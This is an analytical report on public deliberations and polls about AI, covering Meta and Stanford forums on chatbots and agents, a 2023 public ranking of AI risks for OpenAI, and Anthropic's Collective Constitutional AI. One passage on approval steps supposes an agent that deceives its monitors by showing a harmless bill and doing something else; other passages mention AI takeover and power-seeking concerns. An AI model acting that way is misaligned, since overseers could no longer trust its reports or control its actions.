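After deliberation, at most 5% of participants in any country said it was unnecessary to tell users that they were talking to a chatbot. Participants disagreed about how often to tell them. The most popular option in every country was to tell them once, at registration, but no country had a majority for it. Support for a reminder with every answer dropped from 34% to 19% in the United States and from 22% to 6% in Spain, perhaps because participants had considered what using such a chatbot would be like.

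The table gives the share in favour of other proposals after deliberation.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, even without telling the user | 30.2% | 24.7% | 37.9% | 34.0% |
| Use past conversations, with the user's knowledge | 77.6% | 74.4% | 84.4% | 74.5% |
| The same, if the user can also see and delete the history | 83.4% | 81.4% | 87.8% | 78.0% |
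| Use online activity to personalise, with no mention of permission | 65.0% | 32.1% | 58.5% | 43.4% |
| Use online activity with the user's permission | 83.2% | 58.4% | 79.6% | 70.6% |
| Be as humanlike as possible, even without telling the user | 23.6% | 14.8% | 18.8% | 18.7% |
| Be as humanlike as possible, with the user's knowledge | 63.4% | 57.9% | 61.5% | 51.7% |
| Limit conversations to friendly companionship, not romance | 78.2% | 77.8% | 76.6% | 72.8% |
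| Let informed users do as they like, including romance | 37.7% | 37.2% | 37.2% | 36.6% |
| Let users do as they like within the law, informed or not | 63.7% | 47.3% | 47.5% | 41.8% |

Support for chatbot memory and humanlike behaviour rose from a minority to a majority in all four countries when the user was told about it. Participants were divided on whether a chatbot should seem human, but they firmly opposed one that seemed human without the user knowing. Majorities also accepted chatbots that help people with their human relationships if the other person knew about it, but opposed them if the other person did not.

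In every country, fewer than four in ten accepted romance with the chatbot itself, even on the condition that users were informed. The final proposal in the table drops that condition and so appears more permissive, yet it was more popular in every country, by 26 points in Brazil. The most likely reason is that the other proposal contains the word "romantic". If one word can make that much difference, the people who write the proposals have considerable influence over the results, even if they don't intend to.

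### What the 2023 poll asked about danger

Apart from the proposals, participants said whether they agreed with eight statements about chatbots. The three favourable statements were that chatbots save companies time and resources, help people become more creative, and will make people feel less lonely. The five critical ones were that chatbots may misread questions or give wrong answers, raise privacy concerns, will make students lose their ability to think critically, replicate biases in their training data, and spread fake news.

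None of the eight statements or the report's proposals is about loss of control, weapons or extinction. Participants could become more positive about AI and more critical of it at the same time. Agreement that chatbots replicate bias rose from 57.3% to 69.0% in the United States and from 52.6% to 63.9% in Spain, while worry about students fell in all four countries.

Two proposals are only loosely related to control or misuse. Majorities in every country wanted chatbots that provide information to be predictable, but the alternative offered was "edgy" answers, so participants were mostly choosing a tone of voice. Majorities also wanted a chatbot built for one task to refuse questions outside it, with support ranging from 51.9% in Brazil to 67.5% in the United States. That rule would stop a bank's chatbot from helping someone make a pathogen, but only because the chatbot would refuse all requests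 unrelated to banking, and nothing in the report suggests that participants had weapons in mind.

Chang and colleagues print no excerpts from the discussions and left the arguments people used for later reports. They write in their conclusion that participants highlighted job displacement, privacy violations and the spread of misinformation as risks. Job displacement was not among the eight statements or the proposals, so participants either raised it themselves or picked it up from the briefings or the experts. Since a concern from outside the questionnaire reached the report, a widespread fear of catastrophe could have done so too.

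Participants also wanted to tell technology companies that privacy and data security are paramount and that companies should be open about how they use data. This was the closest the poll came to letting participants choose the topic, and the report's account of their replies does not mention catastrophe. That is very weak evidence that they were unconcerned about it, because they had just spent hours on how chatbots should remember and behave, and the report covers their messages in one sentence.

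### AI agents in five more countries, October 2024

Meta and Stanford held the next poll, on AI agents, in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports 887 participants, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports a control group of 1,033. The organisers asked how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences" and how agents and users should interact.

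Participants judged nineteen proposals. Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, which houses the Deliberative Democracy Lab, summarised the results in *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. Participants preferred to choose actively what an agent remembers rather than accept a default or be asked only once. They wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing anything, to tell users when they pick up on emotional cues, and to be open about the tasks they complete. The lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* adds that participants liked humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues, and preferred agents tailored to their region or culture.

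The finding most relevant to control is that participants were less comfortable with agents completing tasks autonomously if this was not transparent to them. They objected to secrecy at least as much as to autonomy. Transparency can still leave a user without control, as when she learns on Friday that her agent cancelled a hotel booking on Tuesday.

Stanford CDDRL quotes four of the attitude statements. After deliberating, fewer participants agreed that people will feel less lonely with AI or that more proactive agents are intrusive, and more agreed that agents save companies time and make people more creative. None of the four is about loss of control, weapons or extinction. The brief does not list the remaining statements, so one of them could cover these risks, but neither Stanford's nor Meta's summary contains any sign of one. Stanford again left participants' reasoning to future reports,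 and the brief contains no excerpts from the discussions.

Four of these five publics became markedly more favourable to AI. The share who saw a positive impact rose from 77.2% to 88.7% in Nigeria, from 76.0% to 87.8% in Turkey, from 71.3% to 83.1% in India and from 75.5% to 83.9% in Saudi Arabia. South Africa barely moved, from 62.7% to 63.8%. At most, the increases suggest that learning about AI agents calms the fears the agenda covered, such as intrusive software and careless use of data. These figures too lack a comparison with the controls.

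### Approval before an action is final

Stanford's Industry-Wide Forum extended the discussion of AI agents beyond one company. It began with Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. Its adviser was the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into AI. DoorDash and Microsoft joined before the forum met, according to the lab's *DoorDash and Microsoft join Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum on Future of AI Agents*. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part.

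The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about high-stakes uses in medicine and finance. They became more open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards for privacy or user control, such as requiring the agent to get approval before finalising an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing. The release gives no percentages, lists no attitude statements and quotes no participants. It does not mention weapons, extinction or systems escaping control, though participants may have raised such concerns without Stanford reporting them.

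The preference for low-risk tasks makes sense when an agent is useful but not reliable. A user can return the wrong brand of coffee, but may not recover a month's rent sent to the wrong account, and a mistake with medication can be worse. A final approval step lets the user catch errors before the agent acts, while the agent still does most of the work. For example, the agent might find the electricity bill, fill in the amount and the payee, and then wait for the user to check both and approve the payment.

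Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists this finding under "Consent, Autonomy, and Human Oversight". In debates about frontier AI, "human oversight" refers to something more demanding. The governments at Bletchley worried about systems whose behaviour departs from what people intend. An approval step works only if the agent stops at it and truthfully describes what it is about to do. An agent that deceives the people monitoring it would show its owner a harmless electricity bill and do something else. The published findings cover what a person should get to decide when the agent works as designed, but not whether participants would trust it to keep working that way.

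Requiring the user's approval also doesn't prevent misuse, because someone using an agent to commit fraud or plan an attack will approve every step. Participants thought about agents as customers who wanted to be safe from their own software, which was natural given what the organisers asked them.

The finding bears on the slower kind of loss of control, in which people hand over one decision after another until it is hard to take them back. A public that insists on approving consequential actions is resisting that drift, but the approval step also made people more willing to let agents into medicine and finance. Approval can quickly become a reflex when people are asked for it many times a day. The forum is decent evidence that people want the final say over what an agent does for them, but it doesn't show whether they fear losing the ability to have it.

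The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, an essay on its work with the forum, addresses the general problem more directly. It objects that choices about autonomy and oversight "are being made by default" and says that AI companies should not be the only ones to decide how these systems evolve. If participants heard this argument from the adviser, it partly prompted their wish for oversight.

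Meta's poll on smart glasses, held in the same month, included a similar question. The poll is labelled a forum on "Frontier AI and AI Wearables" in one table of the report on its Indian participants, but the proposals were about glasses and who should make the rules for using them. Among the 261 Indian participants, support for glasses that decide when to record fell from 52.5% to 39.4% after deliberation. (The accompanying text gives 29.4%, but the stated fall of 13.1 points matches 39.4%.) Support for recording only at the user's direction was 81% both before and after.

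One participant said that "we should control the glasses, not the [other way around]". This is the closest the published excerpts from these polls come to a fear of losing control, though the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab presents it as a point about privacy and personal autonomy. Asked to imagine the world in ten years, participants also worried about losing critical thinking skills. But even after deliberation, half of them supported letting the AI assistant on the glasses decide how people may use them in public.

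Stanford has announced another Industry-Wide Forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider scope. No results from it appear to be public as of early October 2026. A seminar notice on Stanford FSI's *Information Technology* page describes a "recently completed" 2026 forum, but it links to the results from November 2025, so it is probably about the earlier forum.

### What Meta says it changed

Meta did not promise to act on the 2023 results, but it now publishes an account of how it used them. In *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, Meta says the poll guided features that disclose what the AI is doing, such as notifications to users, and informed its approach to what chatbots remember. It also says the poll helped a team of designers and product experts decide that agents should have a more neutral default setting.

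These effects are plausible and match what participants asked for, but they are hard to check. Meta does not say what it would have done otherwise, and it might well have added notifications without consulting the 1,545 participants. The evidence is clearer for an earlier forum on bullying in virtual reality, which Meta says played a direct role in the addition of "mute assist", a form of automatic speech detection, to the tools for creators in its virtual worlds.

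Meta's account of the 2023 poll leaves out one of the firmest results, that more than seven in ten participants in every country wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship. It mentions participants' concern for vulnerable users, which may overlap with this result, but no decision about romantic use. Meta's pages on the 2024 poll and the Industry-Wide Forum describe findings but no product changes.

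Meta has also overstated some results. Its *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) says the deliberations increased support for letting chatbots use past conversations, as long as people know about it. In Stanford's figures, support rose in Spain and the United States but fell slightly in Brazil and Germany. Spain was the only country where the participants' average rose significantly more than the controls', and in the United States the difference in differences was 0.00. The same announcement says that perspectives changed "by as much as 20.5%" on some questions. That number appears to be the German participants' gain in knowing what a hallucination is, which is a change in knowledge rather than opinion.

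In its summary of the 2024 poll, Meta concludes that the public in the five countries broadly supports the company's vision of personalised AI, and adds that "personal superintelligence" is on the horizon. Many experts' fears about losing control centre on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Meta presents it only as a future benefit and does not say that anyone asked the participants about it.

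### The sponsor's questions and Stanford's safeguards

Critics of company-sponsored deliberation tend to look at what happens before anyone deliberates. A technical paper on such projects by Canning Malkin and Alnemr examines the commissioning context, purpose and remit as well as the outcomes, according to a notice in The Living Library. Meta had the most influence over the remit. It chose the countries in 2023 and the subject jointly with Stanford. The guiding questions for the Industry-Wide Forum, as Meta gives them, were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Both questions rest on the premise that the companies will build agents and people will use them, so a participant who thought that the most capable agents should not exist yet would have had to dispute that premise.

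The polls had safeguards against bias within those limits. In 2023, an advisory committee vetted the briefings, and the experts on the panels disagreed with one another. In 2025, outside reviewers did the vetting, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, and academics from two Indian institutions. Some of them also sat on the expert panels, which gave a small group two chances to shape the discussion. Having six sponsors rather than one also helps, because a question that suits Meta may not suit PayPal, but all six have a stake in people adopting agents.

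Stanford's publication of the results is probably the most useful safeguard. The lab's 2023 report includes participants' and controls' ratings of 36 items in every country, and without those tables nobody outside could have caught the problems in Meta's announcement. In its release on the 2024 poll, Stanford also promised that independent researchers would evaluate the data and that past participants would get calls telling them what Meta did with their answers. The release on the Industry-Wide Forum is less open. It has no numbers and includes an invitation to contact the lab for a full briefing.

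None of these measures affects which subjects reach the agenda. A vetting committee can make a briefing on chatbot memory fairer, and competing experts can argue every side of it, but neither can add a subject such as biological weapons. This limit comes from the polls' remit rather than their method, since Stanford also runs polls on public policy, including one on Colorado's AI law in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.

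Meta says that a subject suits a forum when it is significant for society, poses hard trade-offs and affects a whole category of governance instead of a single product. The question of whether a company should release a model when its own tests cannot rule out meaningful help with biological weapons would meet all three criteria. Meta's list of its forums, updated in June 2026, does not include that question. It covers climate misinformation, bullying in virtual reality, chatbots, agents and glasses. A company that makes chatbots does have good reason to ask how they should behave, and it can act on the answers directly. People who use its products every day also have relevant experience, which they lack with pathogens.

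## A public ranking of AI risks for OpenAI, 2023

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports on a June 2023 pilot in which 1,000 Americans ranked concerns about AI safety for OpenAI. Participants chose between pairs of statements online and could add statements for others to vote on, so they had more influence over the agenda than people in the Stanford polls. But they had much less help in thinking about the risks. The report describes no briefing, expert session or group discussion before the votes.

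Risks from advanced AI, such as systems "taking over", ranked sixth out of fifteen categories of concern, ahead of bias and jobs. None of the report's four main findings mentions this.

### How the list of statements came about

The organisers wanted to know which risks from large language models (the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT) the public would like companies to measure and reduce. Divya Siddarth, a co-founder of the project, argued in OpenAI Forum's *The Importance of Public Input in Designing AI Systems* (2023), a recorded conversation, that people have to understand what a technology does before they can make most other decisions about it. But she said nobody can expect the public to design the tests. The organisers therefore asked people what worried them and planned to match the answers to tests afterwards.

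Each statement was supposed to complete a sentence about what the participant wanted to ensure in "making AI safe for the public". The organisers wrote 92 seed statements so that the first participants had something to vote on. One was that the language model "does not pretend to be human". Participants added 44 that passed moderation, for a total of 136. The five highest-scoring statements all came from participants.

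The moderators removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or impossible for the organisers to act on. Their example of the last kind was a participant's view that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". The rule was reasonable for a project about tests, since no test follows from that statement, but it meant that nobody could vote for abandoning AI altogether. The results therefore don't show how popular that view was.

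The 1,000 participants matched the US population on age, gender, income and region. OpenAI also sent the poll to some ChatGPT users, and it is unclear from the report whether their votes counted towards the ranking. If they did, the scores overrepresent the views of people who already used the product. Saffron Huang, the project's other co-founder, pointed out in the OpenAI Forum conversation that a representative sample also has a drawback, because it includes more people who know little about the subject or have little interest in it. Voting began without any briefing, so many participants were probably comparing technical risks they had never thought about.

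### From votes to scores

The organisers used All Our Ideas, a free website for what its creators call wiki surveys. Salganik and Levy (2015), in *Wiki Surveys*, describe how it works:

1. A voter sees one question and two statements, which the software picks.
2. She chooses the statement she prefers, or answers that she can't decide.
3. Another pair appears immediately, and she can continue for as long as she likes.
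4. At any point she can write a statement of her own. If the organisers approve it, later voters will see it among their pairs.

Voters can't choose which pairs they vote on, so they can't easily push a favourite up the list. The results are on a separate screen, which makes people less likely to copy the majority.

The site uses these choices to give each statement a score from 0 to 100. The score is the estimated percentage chance that a randomly chosen voter would prefer that statement to another one chosen at random.

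The software has to estimate this chance because voters see only a fraction of the possible pairs (136 statements make 9,180). Salganik and Levy assume that each voter *j* attaches some value *v* to every statement, and that the votes reflect the differences between these values. In simplified notation, the score of statement *i* is

score of *i* = 100 × average of Φ(*v*ⱼᵢ − *v*ⱼₖ)

where the average covers every voter *j* and every rival statement *k*. The function Φ, the cumulative normal curve, converts a difference in value into a probability. It gives 0.5 when the voter values both statements equally and about 0.84 when she values the first by one unit more. The model also assumes that voters' values for any one statement follow a bell curve, which lets it fill in pairs that a person never saw.

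The Collective Intelligence Project describes the score more simply as a ratio of wins to losses. But a statement that won two out of three contests would have a ratio of 2, so the top score of 67 is better read as roughly the percentage of contests won.

A small example shows what the number means. Suppose ten people each compare all three pairs that can be made from these statements:

- A: Companies test AI systems before release.
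- B: Nobody can use AI to make a biological weapon.
- C: People know when they are talking to a chatbot.

A beats B by 7 votes to 3 and beats C by 8 to 2. B beats C by 6 to 4. Each statement was in 20 comparisons, so A won 75% of its comparisons, B won 45% and C won 30%.

| Statement | Wins | Score | Score after adding D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Tests before release | 15 of 20 | 75 | 83 |
| B: No biological weapons | 9 of 20 | 45 | 63 |
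| C: Knowing it is a chatbot | 6 of 20 | 30 | 53 |
| D: No rules at all | – | – | 0 |

Biological weapons score 45, a little below average. The votes would be the same whether all ten people were very frightened of these weapons and thought testing was the best protection, or all ten thought the whole subject overblown, because a voter can only say which of two statements she prefers. The last column shows the effect of adding a fourth statement, D, that AI should have no rules, which loses every comparison. The score for biological weapons rises from 45 to 63, although nobody has changed their mind about them.

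A low score therefore means only that voters found a statement less pressing than the others on the list. The scores of all the statements have to average 50, so some must be low even if the public is worried about everything on the list.

A statement about people becoming too attached to chatbots as romantic partners or friends probably illustrates this. It scored 37, one of the lowest scores in the real exercise, yet a large majority of the Americans in the Stanford poll that October wanted chatbots to stay out of romance. The questions and the participants were different, but it seems likely that many Americans disliked romantic chatbots and still thought other problems were more urgent.

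Small gaps between scores mean little. The report gives no vote counts or margins of error. In a New York City survey that Salganik and Levy analyse, people voted an average of about 22 times. If participants here voted at the same rate, each of the 136 statements would have appeared in roughly 325 comparisons. The margin of error would be five or six points, and larger for statements added late, so first place (67) and fifth place (63) would be too close to separate. Wording also matters. A statement about models being "used to spread misinformation" ranked 8th, while one about their being "used for disinformation" ranked 35th, although disinformation is deliberate misinformation.

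### The highest and lowest statements

The table shortens most of the statements.

| Rank | Statement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People have a full understanding of AI models; relying too much on something they don't understand is "a huge concern" | 67 |
| 2 | There is enough regulation to make AI a positive for society | 66 |
| 3 | There are controls to check facts, detect hate speech and planned or live-streamed violence, and not answer harmful questions | 64 |
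| 4 | AI "is used to help (not hurt) people" | 64 |
| 5 | Nobody uses AI for "subversive purposes", and people with access to its development are transparent about what each module does | 63 |
| 132–133 | People do not become overly attached to chatbots as romantic partners or friends | 37 |
| 132–133 | The language model does just repeat what its user will agree with (a "not" is probably missing) | 37 |
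| 134 | "AI models are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons" | 35 |
| 135 | The models should be free to speak as they wish, as people are | 33 |
| 136 | Get rid of regulations and disclaimers and let AI run wild | 20 |

Participants wrote about a third of the statements, so by luck alone theirs would fill the top five places about 0.3% of the time. *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), written by the platform's operator, Citizens Foundation, concludes that the public expanded the expert agenda instead of merely validating it. The 44 additions did expand the list, but their high rankings may have more to do with how people wrote them.

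In two earlier wiki surveys, Salganik and Levy found that participants' ideas took most of the top ten places despite having a lower average score than the organisers' ideas. Participants had contributed more ideas, and the quality of those ideas varied more, so they included some of the most popular as well as some of the least popular. In the AI exercise the organisers' statements outnumbered the participants' by two to one, so of these two explanations only the variation in quality could apply. Participants also wrote broad statements, while the organisers wrote about particular items that somebody could test. The first, third and fifth statements each combine several concerns, and hardly anyone could object to AI helping people and not hurting them. A voter who cares about any one part of a broad statement has a reason to prefer it to a narrow one.

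### Where catastrophic risk appeared

After the vote, the organisers sorted the statements into fifteen categories. An appendix to the Collective Intelligence Project report ranks them by average score.

| Rank | Category | What the statements were about | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oversight | Human oversight, monitoring and control of AI systems | 5 |
| 2 | Understanding | Public understanding of AI and of the reasons for its outputs | 5 |
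| 3 | Governance | Regulation, transparency, accountability | 32 |
| 4 | Misuse | Scams, hacking, surveillance, weapons, disinformation, violence | 19 |
| 5 | Performance and truthfulness | Accuracy and reliability | 12 |
| 6 | Advanced AI | Agents "taking over" or developing survival instincts | 10 |
| 7 | Ecosystem | Monopolies, arms races, open source | 6 |
| 8 | Diversity and inclusion | Unequal treatment of different groups | 14 |
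| 9 | Social and economic | Jobs, inequality, democracy, environment | 21 |
| 10 | Legality | Copyright, false claims by sellers, general compliance | 5 |
| 11 | Ethics and behaviour | Privacy, persuasion, toxicity, child safety | 18 |
| 12 | Cognitive impact | Critical thinking, literacy, creativity | 3 |
| 13 | Wellbeing | Mental and social health | 4 |
| 14 | Accessibility and who is affected | Access to the systems and who bears the effects | 9 |
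| 15 | Non-interference | Excessive regulation | 3 |

The numbers add up to 166 instead of 136, presumably because some statements belong to more than one category.

Eleven of the categories describe a type of harm, and the other four concern how to deal with harms. Among the eleven, advanced AI came third, behind misuse and unreliable performance. On average, participants gave statements about AI takeover higher priority than statements about jobs, bias, copyright, privacy or child safety. This would surprise anyone who assumes that the public cares about everyday harms and only specialists worry about AI takeover. The result is decent evidence because participants compared alternatives and the sample was much larger than the People's Panel.

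However, a category's average depends heavily on which statements are in it. One dull statement about jobs, written by an organiser, lowers the average for jobs. The report does not quote any of the ten advanced-AI statements, which are in a separate spreadsheet, or give the number that came from participants. None was in the top five, and none was in the bottom five except perhaps the one about nuclear weapons, so the others must have scored between 37 and 63. None of the statements quoted in the report mentions extinction.

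It is therefore unclear whether participants raised the concern about takeover themselves. They may have written some of the ten statements, but nearly every voter was prompted in a weak sense, because she saw a statement somebody else had written. No speaker had argued for the concern, though, so the result depends less on a persuasive expert than a vote at the end of a citizens' assembly would.

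The ranking has no separate category for mass-casualty weapons. The report groups biological weapons and hacking with scams and censorship under misuse, and the misuse statements it quotes are about false information, hate speech, violence and harm in general. Misuse came fourth overall, but the report doesn't show whether weapons raised or lowered the category's average.

The only statement quoted in the report that mentions weapons, that AI models are dangerous and "should be regulated like nuclear weapons", ranked third from last. A participant most likely wrote it, because the organisers wrote their statements to complete the sentence in the prompt and this one doesn't, but the report doesn't name the author.

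The proposal's low rank does not necessarily mean that the public disagreed with the experts who compare AI with nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which AI experts and public figures signed, calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. It addresses how much attention the risk deserves, not whether AI companies should follow the rules for nuclear material. A voter could accept the experts' claim and reject the participant's proposal, or could have found the proposal overheated next to a calm statement about testing. With a score of 35, the proposal still won about a third of its contests, in a year when the most familiar AI system was a chatbot that made factual errors.

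The fear of losing control may have ranked higher when it was expressed in plainer language. The top category, oversight, covered whether people can monitor and control AI systems and how much those systems depend on human input. The category contained only five statements, and "control" could refer to supervising a hospital's scheduling software as easily as to stopping a rogue agent, but it is also the ordinary word for what the experts want to keep.

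### Regulation and governance

The organisers' first finding was that people want regulation and "categorically reject" a "Wild West". The votes support the first part well. The call for sufficient regulation came second, the demand to scrap regulation came last by 13 points, and excessive regulation ranked last among the categories. Participants' free-form comments also support it. Some were "terrified" by how companies make decisions, and a visually impaired person who relied heavily on AI still wanted companies to develop it ethically and responsibly. "Categorically" is a bit strong, since the demand to scrap regulation still won one contest in five. The ranking also doesn't show how strict participants wanted regulation to be, and the report's only evidence on this is the low score for rules like those for nuclear weapons.

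The second finding was that people care more about good governance than about any specific risk. Oversight, understanding and governance ranked as the top three concerns, and all are about how to deal with risks. The Collective Intelligence Project had hoped to learn which dangers to test for, but acknowledged that the leading concerns went beyond what tests could address.

This finding is good evidence that people want someone in charge of AI, but it does not show that they consider any particular danger, including a catastrophic one, to be minor. The method compares remedies with harms, which gives a general remedy an advantage. Suppose one voter fears pathogens, another fears scams and a third fears for her job. Each will probably choose "good oversight" over the other two voters' fears, since oversight might help with her own. Oversight can then beat every specific risk even though no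 voter thinks it matters more than the risk she fears most.

### Overreliance and misuse

The third finding, that people want to avoid overreliance on technology "we do not understand", is based on the top-scoring statement. In its summary, the Collective Intelligence Project describes that statement as being about systems that "people, and researchers" do not fully understand, but the participant had not mentioned researchers. The difference matters because many experts worry that even developers cannot explain why a model behaves as it does. A wish that ordinary users knew what a chatbot is would be a different and much milder complaint. The statement is also about both understanding and reliance, so a vote for it could have been for either point.

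Six participants later discussed the idea at a roundtable with OpenAI. One of them, who used ChatGPT every day, compared it with GPS, which had stopped people learning their way around. She feared losing the ability to think critically and form opinions, and saw herself "falling into that same trap". Another said that the models would eventually make every decision better than people could, and that once governments and other institutions relied on them, people would "lose control over our life". This participant thought that might be better, "but it also scares me a lot".

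The first worry is about skills and has little to do with catastrophe. Voters did not give it special weight, since the three statements on critical thinking and similar abilities came twelfth of fifteen. The second is very close to the slower kind of loss of control, although the speaker feared systems that decide well, partly because relying on them might look like an improvement. The overreliance finding therefore overlaps with an expert concern, but the clearest evidence for this is one person's remark after the vote. It would be wrong to say that the 1,000 voters put loss of control first.

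The fourth finding was that misuse ranked highest of the eleven types of harm. The public shared a general concern with experts who fear AI-assisted pathogens, which is that people will use a working system for bad ends. The third-ranked statement was that a model should not answer harmful questions, which is also one of the experts' safeguards. A filter that blocks instructions for making a pathogen would satisfy it.

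The voters may have had different harms in mind, however. "Harmful questions" appears in a statement about fact-checking, hate speech and live-streamed violence, and the person who wrote it was probably thinking of social media. These harms can be serious, but they come from many small acts and, unlike a pathogen, leave a society time to respond. The misuse finding supports safeguards that would help against both kinds of harm, but it is little evidence that voters were ranking the danger of mass casualties.

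### The roundtable and OpenAI's response

The roundtable was the only discussion in the exercise. The organisers chose its members from participants who had said they wanted to attend. They contacted the first few to reply, spoke to each for 15 to 30 minutes to check that they were seriously interested, and invited six. These six were more engaged than the average participant and cannot represent the other 994. But they could explain their views, which voters could not, and they gave feedback on the draft recommendations.

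They also learned from the experts. In an hour or two with them, one man discovered that a chatbot does not generally update itself from its conversations, so he had not been able to teach his the traits he wanted. He wished the information had been public so that he "didn't have to learn it just now". The voters never had this chance to get a more accurate view of the product.

The report recommends that AI companies monitor the effects of their products after release, develop tests for overreliance, show that they enforce their usage policies, share data on how people use the models, invest in public understanding, and create forums for public input. None of these six recommendations is specifically about weapons or takeover, although the appendix suggests testing for "power-seeking" behaviour in response to the advanced-AI category.

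The organisers may have thought that companies were already dealing with those dangers. They praised Anthropic's safety policy of the time as the closest thing to a plan for monitoring released models, but complained that it covered harmful use only for national security threats and security vulnerabilities, and left out harms such as scams, disinformation and hate speech. That is a good reason to concentrate on neglected harms, but doing so makes the recommendations a poor guide to how participants ranked advanced AI.

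OpenAI had agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant joining the roundtable and then considering and responding to the results, and it did so. In its response, printed in the report, OpenAI agrees that overreliance needs more thorough evaluation and a clearer explanation, and notes that it had already discussed the risk when it released GPT-4. It also mentions its existing work on AI literacy, its network of outside testers and its grants to ten teams working on public input. It says it is committed to research and partnerships "aligned with the report's recommendations".

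OpenAI's response doesn't name a new test, set a date or say which recommendations the company would not follow. Lama Ahmad, who led the company's public-input projects, had set a higher standard in July. In the OpenAI Forum conversation, she called acting on the results "really, really critical" and suggested that OpenAI could explain publicly why it did or did not do something. In September, an article on the company's forum went further. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) said that the ranked list would inform model evaluations and release criteria. That would have given the list real influence, because release criteria decide whether a model goes on sale at all, but the response does not mention them.

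There is no clear sign that the exercise had a later effect. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies*, a page on its wider programme, still says the outcomes "will be used" for evaluations, release criteria, standards and regulation. The Citizens Foundation account calls the exercise an early example of the platform's use in high-stakes AI governance but does not identify anything OpenAI changed because of it. OpenAI later collected public views on its Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave, and may have used lessons from the 2023 pilot to do so.

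## Public input on how models should behave

In 2023 Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, trained an experimental model on rules that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. OpenAI funded ten teams that year to try out public decision-making about AI's rules. In August 2025 OpenAI compared the views of about 1,000 other people with its own guidance for its models. These pilots gathered views on how a model should behave, whereas the 2023 risk ranking covered what worried people.

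Some of the people who wrote rules for Anthropic mentioned AI systems ruling or wiping out humanity, and a large majority of voters agreed that a chatbot should not want to do either. This is fairly weak evidence of concern, because the voters agreed with almost everything they voted on. OpenAI's 2025 study is even weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the company chose the examples and was looking for matters of taste and opinion.

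### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Constitutional AI is a method of training a model on a written set of principles, called a constitution. During training, the model compares two possible answers using a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and its choices shape its later behaviour. Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution itself, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

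*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project produced a public alternative. They recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population on age, gender, income and region. Participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Trials without this filter had attracted a lot of spam.

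The participants were probably more interested in AI than most Americans, and more likely to have come across warnings about extinction. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But hearing of a product takes much less interest than reading about it and discussing it.

A web page invited participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" They used Polis, an online tool where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with. Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer than 30, before they could add one. They had instructions and a list of common questions, but no expert sessions and no discussion with one another.

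Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators kept only 275 of the statements, under rules much like those of the risk ranking. For example, they removed one participant's statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of doing so. They would presumably also have removed a demand that Anthropic stop building more powerful models. Participants were free to propose rules, but only for a chatbot, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise did not cover a company's governance or other organisational decisions.

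### How much agreement a rule needed

Polis sorted the voters into two groups with similar voting patterns. The organisers then scored each statement by multiplying the shares that agreed:

group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

A statement needed a score of at least 0.723 to enter the public constitution. The organisers set this threshold by going down the ranked statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number they counted in Anthropic's constitution. If support was equal in both groups, a statement needed about 85% in each. A statement with 95% support in one group and 70% in the other would score 0.665 and fail.

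The smaller group contained about a third of the voters but had as much influence on the score as the larger one, so the larger group could not simply outvote it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a work of legal theory, objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. That is fair, since a rule could pass even if a quarter of one group didn't support it.

The resulting list had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's. Huang and colleagues found that about half the concepts overlapped. The public put more weight than Anthropic on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The public also tended to describe what a chatbot should do, while Anthropic tended to describe what it should avoid.

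### Extinction, obedience and weapons

The table covers the statements most closely related to catastrophic risk. The numbers come from Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023).

| Statement | Author | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| "The AI shouldn't act in a way that might threaten humanity" | Organisers | Part of principle 24 |
| "The AI should not wish to eradicate humans" | Participant | Part of principle 24 |
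| "AI should never control humans" | Participant | Part of principle 7 |
| "The AI should not have the ambition to rule or lead humans" | Participant | Part of principle 7 |
| "The AI must respect human autonomy" | Participant | Principle 75 |
| "The AI should be obedient to the user" | Organisers | Not in the public constitution |

Huang and colleagues do not report the votes on each statement, but the threshold for inclusion and the sizes of the two groups imply that roughly four in five voters or more agreed with each included statement.

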